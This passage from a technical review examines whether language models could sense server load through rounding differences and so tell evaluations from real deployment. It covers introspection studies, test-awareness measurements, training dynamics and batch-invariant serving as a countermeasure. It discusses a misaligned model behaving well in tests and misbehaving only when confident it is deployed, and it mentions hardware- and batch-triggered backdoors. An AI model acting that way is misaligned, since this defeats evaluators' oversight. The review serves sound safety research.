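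Each batch size seems to shift the activations like a fresh draw of random noise. Khatri compared the activations at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and found that the distances between all three pairs were about equal, in all 224 comparisons outside FP32. If a busier server always pushed the activations the same way, the distance from 4 to 16 would be about the sum of the other two, and the shift would be easier to sense.

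This test rules out a steady drift with load, but the three distances could also be equal if each batch size had its own constant offset, which a model could in principle learn to recognize. Khatri trained classifiers on the activations to recognize sentiment and spam, but not batch size, so the study doesn't rule this out. Its batches were also small by production standards.

Even if a model could sense a change in rounding, it would have trouble attributing it to load. Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, ran Qwen3-8B on fixed texts and changed the order of addition in several ways, including choosing other kernels and splitting the model across two or four GPUs. Each change produced a similar mismatch, 0.17–0.22 nats (units of information) per sequence. When the kernels stayed the same, 99.3% of token log-probabilities agreed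 between runs with 8 and 256 sequences at a time. A model could therefore miss a thirty-fold increase in load, or mistake a change of GPU setup at constant load for a change in load.

Software updates can have an even larger effect. The NVIDIA software change described earlier moved a model's internal values by 1–5%, more than batch size did in most of Khatri's comparisons. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, a forum post on verifying AI computations, notes that noise hides differences in reduction order when the verifier uses another type of hardware. A model would have even more difficulty detecting these differences, because it has only a single run, while the verifier can rerun the computation.

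### Why it might still be possible

Training can store regularities in a model's weights, including the usual value of some internal quantity. Because the weights are the same in every run, the model could respond to a departure from that value without a second run on an idle server for comparison. The error in the stored expectation would have to be smaller than the departure, which is implausible for arbitrary text but less so for quantities that barely depend on the text.

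*FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who deliberately alters a model can make its behaviour depend on the hardware platform it runs on. This is evidence that weights can make a model's behaviour depend on rounding differences. The study kept the batch size at one, so it did not test load. Making behaviour depend on load is also harder, because the platform stays the same throughout an answer while the batch can change at every token.

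The differences aren't always tiny. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B's scores for multiple-choice options when it processed long inputs alone and in batches of eight. The typical score moved by 0.25, or two rounding steps, and the largest change was 1.75, or 14 steps. Only about 6 of the 225 answers changed, but part of the model could respond to a shift in scores even when the answer stays the same.

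Small differences hardly built up as they passed through dozens of layers in Khatri's models. They grew by about 1% per layer, and the deeper layers that Khatri measured were typically only 1.6 times as noisy as an early one.

Chu and colleagues found that rounding differences don't build up over the course of an answer before a token flips. Choosing a token discards any difference too small to change the choice. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) examined what can happen without this step, in loops that feed a model's output back as a continuous quantity instead of a single chosen token. Ordinary language models don't use such loops. Some of the loops shrank rounding differences and others amplified them. In a test on 128 additions in bfloat16, changing the batch layout altered 47% of a small model's answers. When the experimenters removed the rounding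 difference before each step, so that it could not carry over to the next, only 0.8% of the answers changed.

Evidence can accumulate even if the differences don't grow. Suppose load shifts some internal quantity by one-twentieth of its normal variation from token to token. The shift is too small to detect at any single token. Averaging over 400 independent tokens reduces the normal variation by a factor of 20 (the square root of 400), to the size of the shift. After 1,600 tokens, the shift is twice as large as the remaining variation.

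Averaging works only if the shift has the same direction each time and the load stays within the same range for hundreds of tokens. If the direction is random, averaging shrinks the shift as fast as everything else. Much of the disagreement over sensing is therefore about whether rounding under a given load has any consistent component, however small. Khatri's results suggest that there is no general drift, but a component much smaller than the noise could have gone undetected.

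A model also takes its own earlier tokens as input, and load can change these. In Khatri's tests with greedy decoding in bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the token at position 20 in 25% of cases. But after a model writes "New York City", the text doesn't show that it would have written "Queens" at another load. Inferring the load from that text would require the same information an outside observer would need, which is how often the model writes each of these nearly tied answers at each load.

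### Whether models notice changes to their activations

In the most closely related experiments, researchers alter a model's activations while it runs and then ask whether it noticed anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) did this by adding a vector that represents a concept, and found that large Claude models could sometimes report an injected "thought" and name it. Because the injection might simply make a model more likely to answer yes, the study also injected the same vectors before unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. The number of yes answers did not rise.

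Smaller models don't always pass this control. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B both whether it detected an injected thought and whether humans can breathe underwater. The injection made the model more likely to answer yes to both kinds of question, which fully explained its apparent ability to detect the injection.

These injections are much larger than rounding errors. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) subtracts a model's average activations for ordinary words from its activations for a concept, and in most of its experiments adds four times the difference. Rounding errors also probably resemble random vectors much more than concepts, which may make them harder to detect. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asked three models which of ten positions contained an injected concept, and all three did better than the 10% expected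 from guessing. They scored below chance when the injected vectors had the same size but pointed in random directions.

Two other findings make sensing load more plausible. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts, scored detecting an injection separately from naming it, and concluded that detection does not depend on the injection's content. A model sensing load would likewise only need to detect a difference, not interpret it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that models can detect an injection that ended before they began to answer. This is relevant because rounding differences also persist in the cache after the pass that caused them.

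The largest of these studies is Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, with more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models. Ferrara altered activations while the models worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked whether their computation had changed. There were three controls:

- sham runs with no alteration, to catch models that always give the same answer;
- random alterations, which for one model had the same effect on the output as the real ones, to test whether the model merely noticed general disruption;
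- a second copy of the model that saw only the visible text, to test what a reader could infer without access to the activations.

Ferrara scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. None of the eight models reliably did better than guessing. The most precise results come from two of them, which Ferrara tested much more extensively:

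| Source of the signal | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no reports, both models together | AUROC 0.5007 | 0.5 |
| Stated confidence, Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC 0.647 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe on activations, Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% correct | 50% |
| Linear probe on activations, Mistral-7B | 75.0% correct | 50% |
| Reports after special training, Qwen2.5-7B | 200 of 200 correct | 100 of 200 |

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations from outside. In later layers, the probes made no errors on the 48 test cases, which shows that the information was present even though the models did not report it. Qwen2.5-7B almost always answered that nothing had changed, but it stated lower confidence when something had.

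Asking a model about load could therefore give a false sense of security. But the experiment provides little direct evidence that a model can detect rounding, because the experiment's alterations were much larger than those from rounding. In Qwen2.5-7B, they changed the next-token probabilities by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.234, where 0 means no change. In the earlier example where rounding left "know" and "have" almost exactly tied, the divergence was about 0.0005, hundreds of times smaller.

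### What models can tell from the text

Models can get information much more easily from the text itself. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Using the questions they chose as the best for each model, the AUROC for separating the two groups ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

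These scores come from asking models to judge a transcript, so they don't show whether models make the judgment unprompted. Heidari and colleagues looked inside six open models for a distinction between testing and real use. They derived a direction in each model's activations from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. In the best layer, this direction separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Some of that separation may reflect differences in topic and style between the chats and the benchmark questions.

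At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark did not mention being tested. The strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers mentioned it, with a correlation below 0.19 in every layer. As in Ferrara's experiment, a model's words reveal little about what its activations contain.

Text can also change behaviour considerably. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) added different notes to harmful requests in English and five Indian languages. A note saying that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation raised refusals by an average of 13.8 percentage points across four models. A note saying only that responses were logged for service quality raised them by 2.5 points. By comparison, Kadadekar's hand-checked estimate is that batching changed about 0.16% of answers, in either direction.

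### What a load signal would add

Load and text can be compared on the same scale. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that production servers spend 70% of their time in a certain range of load and test servers spend 20%. A model that could sense this range perfectly, and used nothing else, would separate production from tests with an AUROC of

(1 + 0.70 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.75

This is slightly below the lowest score Li and colleagues measured for reading transcripts. If the model identified the range correctly only 60% of the time, its AUROC would fall to 0.55. So for most existing tests, even an unrealistically accurate sense of load would be no better than reading the prompt.

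The load signal could still be useful alongside the text, mostly when the text is ambiguous. In this example, a model that senses perfectly that it is in the range can multiply the odds of production by 3.5. If the text suggests a test at odds of 20 to 1, the odds fall to about 6 to 1, and a test remains the better guess. If the text leaves the odds even, they become 3.5 to 1 for production, a probability of 78%.

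Developers are trying to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, for example by building them from real conversations. If a developer replays a user's request word for word, the model can't tell from the text whether it is reading the original or the copy. Server load would then be one of the few remaining differences, unless the developer reproduced that too.

Many tests based on real traffic are less exact. Li and colleagues examined a method that removes the end of a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one. Even when they replaced as many as nine messages, the text still contained traces of the model that wrote the original. That model's identity explained 8.4–11.3% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed, however many messages they replaced. A model might detect such traces long before it could sense load.

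Even a rare signal could be a problem. *Deployment Awareness* argues that a misaligned model doesn't need to recognize tests if it behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is confident that it is deployed. A load that never occurs in tests could in principle give it that confidence, but a busy server alone could not, because a test that sends all its questions at once also fills the batch.

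## How behaviour could come to depend on load

Training could link a model's behaviour to server load by accident, or somebody could create the link on purpose.

### What training would have to reward

Behaviour could become linked to load by accident only if three conditions hold during training. Load has to vary, because a model can't learn to respond to something that never changes. It has to correlate with reward, so that some behaviour earns more reward at one load than at another. It also has to be easier for the model to use than other cues. If the text gives the same information more clearly, training will mostly strengthen the model's response to the text.

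Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text, usually fails the first condition because its batches keep the same shape throughout. A link between load and behaviour is more likely to form during reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, called rollouts, on an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, and a checker or another model scores them. A separate training engine then raises the probability of the tokens in good answers and lowers it for those in bad ones. In GRPO, a common method, an answer counts as good if it scores above the average of the model's answers to the same question, and its advantage is the rescaled difference from that average.

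### Long answers on an emptying server

Many training systems wait for every answer in a batch before they update the weights, so the longest answers finish on a nearly idle server, as they do in a large test run. *BatchGen* (2026) describes a typical case with 256 answers on 16 GPUs, or 16 per GPU at the start. In the final phase, which takes 30–80% of the generation time, at most eight answers remain, or one for every two GPUs, and each is longer than 40,000 tokens. Under the attention rule described earlier, a GPU would use five splits per request at the start and 64 once it had only one long answer left.

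The imbalance seems to be common. *SortedRL* (2026) examined a batch of 512 in which 80% of answers finished within 3,000 tokens, while the longest 5% could run to the token limit. Xin and colleagues say that splitting the cache matters most when models train as agents, because contexts grow long and each step ends with few requests.

Long answers are also more often wrong. On the MATH benchmark, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and correct ones fewer than 3,000. Part of this gap comes from hard questions needing longer answers. That part would not matter in GRPO, which compares each answer only with others to the same question. But *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that correct answers are usually shorter even for the same question.

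One reason may be that models struggle to recover from a bad start. *Re²* (2026) cut off wrong answers partway and had models continue from there. For most of these answers, accuracy had already dropped significantly when the model was given only the first 20%. A model that starts badly may keep writing without finding the solution. Tokens generated at low load therefore probably belong more often to answers with a negative advantage.

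This meets the first two conditions, at least loosely, but the third is a problem because a model can infer from the text roughly how much it has written. At token 40,000, it doesn't need the rounding of its activations to detect that the answer is long.

Load could still add a little information in GRPO. If the model's other answers to the same question have finished, the one still running is unusually long for that question, and so more likely to be wrong. The text alone might not show this. But a batch usually contains answers to many questions, so the total load is weak evidence of how many answers to any one question have finished.

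Even if a model picked up this cue, it would probably learn something about response length, such as to finish its answer when load is low. To learn to behave well in tests and badly in production, it would need rewards that treat the same misbehaviour differently at different loads. For example, a developer might penalize deception only in small exercises that run a few requests at a time, and reward success in large training batches however the model achieves it. The prompts in the two settings would probably differ too, and they would again be an easier cue than load.

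Some schedulers also weaken the correlation between length and load:

- *RollPacker* (2025) starts more prompts than it needs, keeps those that finish first, and postpones the rest to separate rounds of long answers. In those rounds, long answers share the server with other long answers.
- Partial rollout, which *DARTS* (2026) describes, stops a batch once enough answers are complete and resumes the others in a later batch. The end of a long answer can then run on a full server.
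- Asynchronous training generates new answers while the weights are updating, so the server need not empty at all.

*Seer* (2025) notes that many practitioners still prefer synchronous training because it gives the best convergence and stable rewards, although the last long answers can take nearly half of the generation time.

### What gradients leave out

Training uses backpropagation to decide how to change each weight. Backpropagation calculates the gradient, which is how much the objective would change with a small change in each weight, and it treats arithmetic as exact. For example, the derivative of (a + b) + c with respect to *a* is 1, and so is the derivative of a + (b + c), even if the two sums round to different numbers. The gradient therefore never indicates which change in the weights would make the model's rounding differ more between loads.

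A search method that measures real outputs doesn't have this limitation. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network made only of linear layers, which in exact arithmetic can do no more than a single linear layer. The experimenters scaled its activations down to around 10⁻³⁸, where single-precision numbers can round to zero and the arithmetic stops being linear. Trained with backpropagation, the network recognized 92% of handwritten digits in a test. It reached 96.7% by using the rounding when trained with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score better.

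But backpropagation can still strengthen a model's response to a rounding difference that already exists. The gradient for a weight depends on the activation that the weight multiplies, and that activation is a rounded number. Suppose an activation is 1.01 at low load and 1.00 at high load, and that writing a certain token earns an advantage of +1 at low load and −1 at high load. If the weight's update is proportional to the advantage times the activation, one example of each gives

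1.01 − 1.00 = 0.01

The weight slowly grows, and the model responds more strongly to load. Suppose another activation is 1 in the low-load example and 0 in the high-load example, perhaps because it tracks the length of the text. The same calculation then gives 1 − 0 = 1, so training would strengthen the model's response to that cue 100 times faster than its response to load.

In most reinforcement learning systems, even the 0.01 disappears. The inference engine's activations contain the trace of load, but the training engine computes the gradient from its own activations. It processes the finished answer in one pass, in its own batch, so it might get 1.00 in both examples, and the two updates would cancel. The training engine does receive the tokens, including any that load changed at a near-tie, but an update that makes such a token more probable does so at every load.

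Mixture-of-experts models may be an exception. Some systems use routing replay, which makes the training engine select the same experts as the inference engine did. If load decided a near-tie between two experts during generation, the training engine would repeat that choice, so its activations would depend slightly on the load. It is unknown whether a model could learn anything from such a small effect.

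### What numerical mismatch does to training

The two engines also assign different probabilities to the same tokens, even with identical weights, a problem known as training–inference mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the most probable next token in the inference engine was "that", while the training engine gave a probability of 56% to a colon followed by a blank line. Load is one cause of such differences, but the engines also use different kernels and model implementations.

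The usual remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each token's update by *k* = *p*/*q*, where *p* is the training engine's probability for the token and *q* is the inference engine's. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that

k = p + (1 − p) · e^ε

where ε is the difference between the log odds that the two engines assign to the token. If ε is 0.5, *k* is 1.58 for a token with a probability of 10%, but only 1.006 for one with 99%. The same numerical disagreement therefore matters far more for uncertain tokens.

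In a dense model, Yu and colleagues found values of ε close to zero, as ordinary rounding would produce. Extreme values were much more common in a mixture-of-experts model, largely because the engines sometimes selected different experts. Extreme weights can make exact correction very noisy, so many systems cap *k* or discard the affected tokens. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that one or a few such tokens often triggered a collapse. Such a token might have a probability above 40% in one engine and 1% in the other, while probabilities in the rest of the answer differed by about 0.1 percentage points.

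Several experiments compared standard training with a matched setup, in which both engines give bit-for-bit identical probabilities. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics problems. When the engines differed and nothing corrected for the mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through training and the loss spiked around step 318. Training was stable when importance weighting corrected for the mismatch, and also when the engines matched and no correction was used.

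Xin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a bfloat16 recipe known to collapse. On the standard engine, the reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With matched engines, training did not collapse, and the reward reached 0.843.

The Qwen3-8B example comes from a project that built its own matched inference engine, VeXact. In the project's test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the reward with standard vLLM fell from 0.574 to 0.255, while the VeXact run reached 0.753. Tests on smaller models, including several with different random seeds, also favoured VeXact. As well as adding noise, the mismatch skewed the updates differently for answers with positive and negative advantages when the training engine recomputed the old probabilities.

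These collapses show that training is unstable, not that a model learned to respond to load. A learned response would help the model earn reward while making it behave differently on busy and quiet servers. Here the reward fell, and none of the three comparisons tested the trained models at different loads. The matched setups also removed every numerical difference between the engines at once, so they can't show how much of the harm came from load. In the Thinking Machines experiment, importance weighting alone prevented the collapse, even though the inference engine's numerics still depended on load.

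The VeXact researchers found a sign that training can exploit numerical artifacts. In the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K with standard vLLM, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the one their advantage called for. With VeXact, none did. The researchers think training exploits artifacts in the training engine, so its improvements don't carry over to the engine that writes the answers. This is the closest published evidence to learning from rounding, but the artifacts come from the training engine rather than from load. The 17.3% figure also shows only that some updates moved probabilities the wrong way, which can happen without the model learning to recognize anything.

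The mismatch can change during training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) links its growth to noisy gradients and reports that lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer keeps training stable. Longer answers also change how quickly the batch empties. In a failing run, load could therefore correlate with reward even if the model had learned nothing about load.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

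*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a well-known case of an optimized system that came to rely on physical properties its designer never meant it to use. Thompson used artificial evolution to configure a chip whose connections software can rearrange. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone with 100 logic cells and no clock. Many people thought this was impossible because each cell responds within nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

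Thompson started with 50 random configurations, each a string of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored how clearly its output separated the two frequencies. The better configurations produced more offspring, with random mutations. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly.

Thompson's circuit needed only 32 of the cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing their values made the circuit worse. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked across the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip,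 its score dropped by about 7%, and it needed another 100 generations of evolution to work perfectly there.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) later cited the circuit as an example of evolution exploiting the peculiarities of one chip. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) draws the broader lesson from similar cases that a system can come to exploit anything that can influence its score, including wiring, ambient signals and laboratory conditions. In principle, this could include the rounding on a server.

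However, the analogy with load is weak in several ways. Evolution scored every circuit on the physical chip, so any effect that improved the score could spread. Language model training also scores real outputs, but it changes the weights using gradients that ignore rounding and usually come from another engine. Thompson's circuit had no clock, so it could measure time only through the physical behaviour of its components, whereas a language model can also get information from the text. The circuit also relied on fairly constant conditions and failed when they changed, whereas a model that behaved differently in tests and production because of load would have to respond to a condition that kept changing.

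Thompson's proposed remedy does apply to language models. He planned to test each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that evolution would favour circuits that worked on all of them. If load likewise varied during training, independently of reward, a model would gain nothing from responding to it.

### Dependence by design

Someone can deliberately make a model's behaviour depend on its serving conditions instead of relying on a chance correlation. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can make an image model classify selected pictures differently on different types of GPU. *Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can make an image model behave normally in small batches and maliciously in large ones, through an effect other than rounding. Neither study concerns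 language models, and neither shows that such a dependence can arise unintentionally.

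## How batch-invariant serving works and what it costs

If a request produces exactly the same bits in every batch, neither training nor an attacker can use rounding to connect a model's behaviour to load. Engineers have developed several ways to achieve this, mostly for debugging, repeatable benchmarks and stable reinforcement learning. All of them tend to slow the server, by between a few percent and a factor of ten.

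### One kernel for every batch

Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels for RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention. RMSNorm is the easiest to make batch-invariant, and its kernel gives each token to one core at every batch size. Most cores sit idle when the batch is small, but the operation is then so short that this adds little time.

For matrix multiplication, the server uses a single kernel configuration for all shapes, with one tile size, one tensor-core instruction and no split-K. Thinking Machines' version was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, and the gap was considerably larger for very small batches, which have too few rows to fill the instruction. Gond and colleagues measured a bigger loss with the same kernels. On one matrix shape from Llama-3.1-8B, the batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second and cuBLAS at 527, partly because the batch-invariant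 kernel didn't use some of the GPU's newer features.

Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because its rounding can also depend on which of a request's tokens are already in the cache. The first step is to write new keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel runs. The kernel then always reads one continuous list, with no extra boundary between cached and new tokens.

The second step concerns split-KV. Where a standard kernel chooses the number of splits, Thinking Machines fix the size of each split and let the number vary. For 1,000 cached tokens and a split size of 256, the two methods give:

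| Method | Tokens in each split | Boundaries after tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal splits | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 250, 500, 750 |
| Fixed size of 256 | 256, 256, 256, 232 | 256, 512, 768 |

Both methods provide work for four cores. But if the batch fills up and a standard kernel switches to two splits, its only boundary is after token 500, while the fixed-size boundaries do not move.

Always using four splits would not solve the problem. Suppose the server processes the 1,000th token as part of a 1,200-token prompt. Four equal splits would hold 300 tokens each, so the 1,000th token's sum would be grouped differently. A fixed split size of 256 tokens would keep the boundaries within the first 1,000 tokens the same.

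These kernels made all 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman identical. To measure the slowdown, Thinking Machines sent 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU, with answers of 90 to 110 tokens. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel reduced this to 42, or 1.6 times the standard time. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into making the kernels fast.

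### The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the deterministic mode that SGLang added within two weeks. The mode uses the matrix multiplication kernels from Thinking Machines and supports three attention kernels. FlashInfer and Triton split the cache into pieces of a fixed size. FlashAttention-3 never splits the cache, which is also batch-invariant but leaves cores idle when a few requests have long contexts.

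The deterministic mode also has to control where the server cuts long prompts. Suppose two 6,000-token prompts arrive together, the server can process 8,192 tokens per pass, and the split size is 2,048. Normally, the server would process the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. The cut in the second prompt would then fall 144 tokens past a split boundary, at a point that depends on the first prompt's length. The deterministic mode instead stops at the boundary, after 2,048 tokens of the second prompt, and leaves the rest for later passes.

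For random sampling, the mode computes noise from the request's own seed, adds it to the logits and picks the token with the highest sum. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, it picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. The same logits and seed always give the same token, whichever requests share the batch.

LMSYS tested SGLang's deterministic mode by running prompts 50 times in randomly composed batches. With FlashInfer, one 2,048-token prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. On Qwen3-8B, batches of 256 requests took 24–55% longer in deterministic mode, depending on the attention kernel and the length of the text, with an average of 34% for FlashInfer and FlashAttention-3. LMSYS contrasts this with the 61.5% slowdown that Thinking Machines reported, but the two tests used different engines, and the SGLang test generated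 much longer answers.

vLLM's batch-invariant mode follows the same principle. In the version that Xin and colleagues examined, it never splits attention, uses one fixed configuration for the experts and turns off split-K. It refuses to run expert kernels that don't support batch invariance.

The mode has since become less restrictive. According to vLLM's current documentation, the mode can choose matrix multiplication tile sizes to suit the batch size on recent NVIDIA GPUs. This preserves batch invariance only if every tile size in use adds the terms of a sum in the same order. For LoRA adapters, the mode always splits each sum into 8 sections and adds them in a fixed order, which removes the 128-token threshold described earlier. An earlier version of the documentation listed an H100-generation or newer NVIDIA GPU as a requirement, but the mode now also runs on the A100 and on some AMD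 and Intel chips.

When a model runs on more than two GPUs, the software also has to fix the order in which all-reduce adds their results. With two GPUs, the order doesn't matter, because *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* round to the same number. vLLM's batch-invariant mode fixes the order, but it does not yet support all-reduces whose size is not a multiple of 16 bytes. For those, the server may still switch methods as the batch grows. All the models that vLLM lists as validated avoid this problem.

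### LLM-42: checking tokens after generating them

Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 in January 2026 around the fact that load rarely changes the next token. It generates tokens with fast standard kernels, then checks them before sending them to the user:

1. The server prefills the prompt without mixing in arbitrary other requests, so the first token doesn't depend on load.
2. It generates a window of further tokens, say 32, in an ordinary batch.
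3. It runs the same model over the whole window in one pass of a fixed shape, adding dummy tokens if there are too few real ones. Because the shape never changes, neither does the order of addition.
4. It compares the two versions. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the checking pass's token at that point, and discards the rest.
5. It replaces the window's cached keys and values with those from the checking pass, and continues from there.

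Suppose the fast pass on a busy server produces "New York City" as Feynman's birthplace, but the checking pass produces "Queens". The server discards "New York City", keeps "Queens" and resumes. On a quiet server, the fast pass might have produced "Queens" immediately, and the user would see the same text.

The method requires most kernels to be position-invariant, meaning a request's place in a batch of fixed shape doesn't affect its result. The checking pass also turns off attention splits. Load still changes rounding in the fast passes, but step 5 keeps those differences out of the cache once the checking pass has processed a window.

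Checking is fast because it handles many tokens in parallel, as in prefill. Larger windows take less time per token to check, but a mismatch in one wastes more work. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, checking time fell from 0.75 milliseconds per token in small windows to 0.05 in windows of 512 tokens. The share of tokens the server had to recompute rose from 6.8% with a window of 32 to 46.4% with 256. Gond and colleagues avoid this trade-off by checking small windows from several requests together.

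With LLM-42, the server can also limit its checks to the requests that need repeatable answers. In one test, a batch held 11 requests, one of which needed a repeatable answer. Standard SGLang generated 931 tokens per second and LLM-42 generated 911. SGLang's deterministic mode generated 415, because it used slow kernels for the whole batch. But a developer who wanted to remove the load signal from production would have to check every request, and so would lose this advantage.

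The evidence on that case conflicts. Gond and colleagues found that LLM-42 had higher throughput than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline tests and was 6% slower in the other. Two groups with competing systems got worse results for LLM-42. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode when every request needed checking. LLM-42 rejected 18% of the fast tokens on Qwen3-8B, 24% on Qwen3-32B and 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They suggest the last figure is so high because rounding can change which experts a token uses.

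Xin and colleagues ported LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and compared it with their own system, Detent. With every request checked, LLM-42's median latency was 3.9–5.1 times as long as Detent's. In online tests, the ported LLM-42 performed within about 1% of the original. In offline tests, their planned comparison with the original failed by 44% because it measured speed relative to SGLang's deterministic mode, which had become faster between versions. They changed the comparison after seeing the data, and the two versions of LLM-42 then agreed to within 2%.

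LLM-42 also can't reuse cached text from earlier turns of a conversation, because its prefill and decode add numbers in different orders. This is a serious drawback for chat services.

### CoRun: padding every batch to the same shape

CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues published in August 2026, also uses position-invariant kernels, but it controls the batch instead of checking the tokens. During prefill, each request runs alone. During decode, the batch always has the same number of places, 256 in their tests. If 40 requests are active, the server fills the other 216 places with dummy tokens.

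Because the shape stays the same, the software selects the same kernels at every load. CoRun turns off attention splits during decode, because the splits depend on the requests' lengths as well as their number. It also fixes the all-reduce order and ties each random draw to a request, so the draw doesn't depend on the request's position in the batch.

The argument that this works follows a request token by token. Prefill gives the request the same cache and first logits in any two runs. If the cache is the same before a decode step, the fixed shape gives the same logits, and the same random draw selects the same token. The cache is therefore the same before the next step. The argument holds only if the hardware, software and number of GPUs stay the same.

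Zhao and colleagues tested batch-invariant serving on three large models: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Tencent's Hy3. For 32 prompts per model, the tokens and their log-probabilities were identical whether a request ran alone or in a batch of 32. Each answer had at most eight tokens, so the test provides little evidence about kernels that change only when a context gets long.

Standard vLLM took 37 seconds to finish generating with Qwen3-235B on a set of requests modelled on production traffic, and its batch-invariant mode took about 124 seconds. CoRun spent the first 30 seconds prefilling prompts one at a time and generated nothing. After that, it reached 83% of standard vLLM's peak decode speed. Across six workloads and the three models, CoRun had 15–324% higher throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

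In one test with DeepSeek-V3, CoRun was faster than standard vLLM. On that model, mixing prefill and decode in one pass prevents the server from replaying recorded attention work, and CoRun never mixes them.

Padding wastes computation when a server has few requests. With one active request, padding the batch to more than 64 places made CoRun slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. An operator also has to choose the number of places in advance, and users have to wait if there are more requests than places. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend CoRun for large offline jobs, such as benchmarks, and not for services with varying traffic.

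### Detent: fixing how the server chooses kernels

Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are batch-invariant once their settings are fixed. Detent, which they published in November 2026, therefore keeps those kernels and fixes only the values that let the batch affect which settings are chosen.

To find these values, Detent traces how the selection code computes each setting. This produces a network of values that runs from the batch's properties to the kernel settings. Detent then looks for the smallest set of values, called pins, that would block every path between the two ends if held constant. For FlashAttention-3 on Llama-3.1-70B, the network contains 8,076 values, but three pins are enough. In Qwen3-30B-A3B's expert layers, 16 settings depend on the batch, and a single pin fixes 14 of them. That pin is the row of the tuning table from which the software reads its settings.

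Detent then looks for the fastest value for each pin. Trying every combination would take too long, since Qwen3-30B-A3B has 1,607,040 permitted ones. But attention, expert and other kernels run one after another, so the total time is roughly a sum:

T = C + T₁ + T₂ + … 

Here T₁, T₂ and so on are the times taken by each kind of kernel, and C is the time taken by everything else. The fastest settings for each kind can therefore be found separately, which leaves 3,020 candidates. In one case, Detent measured only 76 of them. Tuning for one workload took 10 to 19 minutes.

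The kernels must also be batch-invariant, so Xin and colleagues rebuilt FlashAttention-3 to use a fixed split size. With this change, Detent can still divide a long context among cores, which the engines' deterministic modes don't do with FlashAttention-3.

They tested Detent on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using four H100 GPUs and both engines. Averaged over the loads in each workload, Detent took 1.04–1.17 times as long per output token as the standard settings, while the engines' deterministic modes took 1.67–10.3 times as long. On the GSM8K math problems, the accuracy of Detent and SGLang's deterministic mode differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

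The 1.04–1.17 figure comes from tuning Detent separately for each load. If an operator changed the settings as load rose and fell, the rounding would depend on load again. The settings from the GSM8K tests could cause this because they split the cache for 8 requests at a time but not for 64. Using the same settings for a workload at every load added only 1.1% to the latency on Llama and 2.7% on Qwen.

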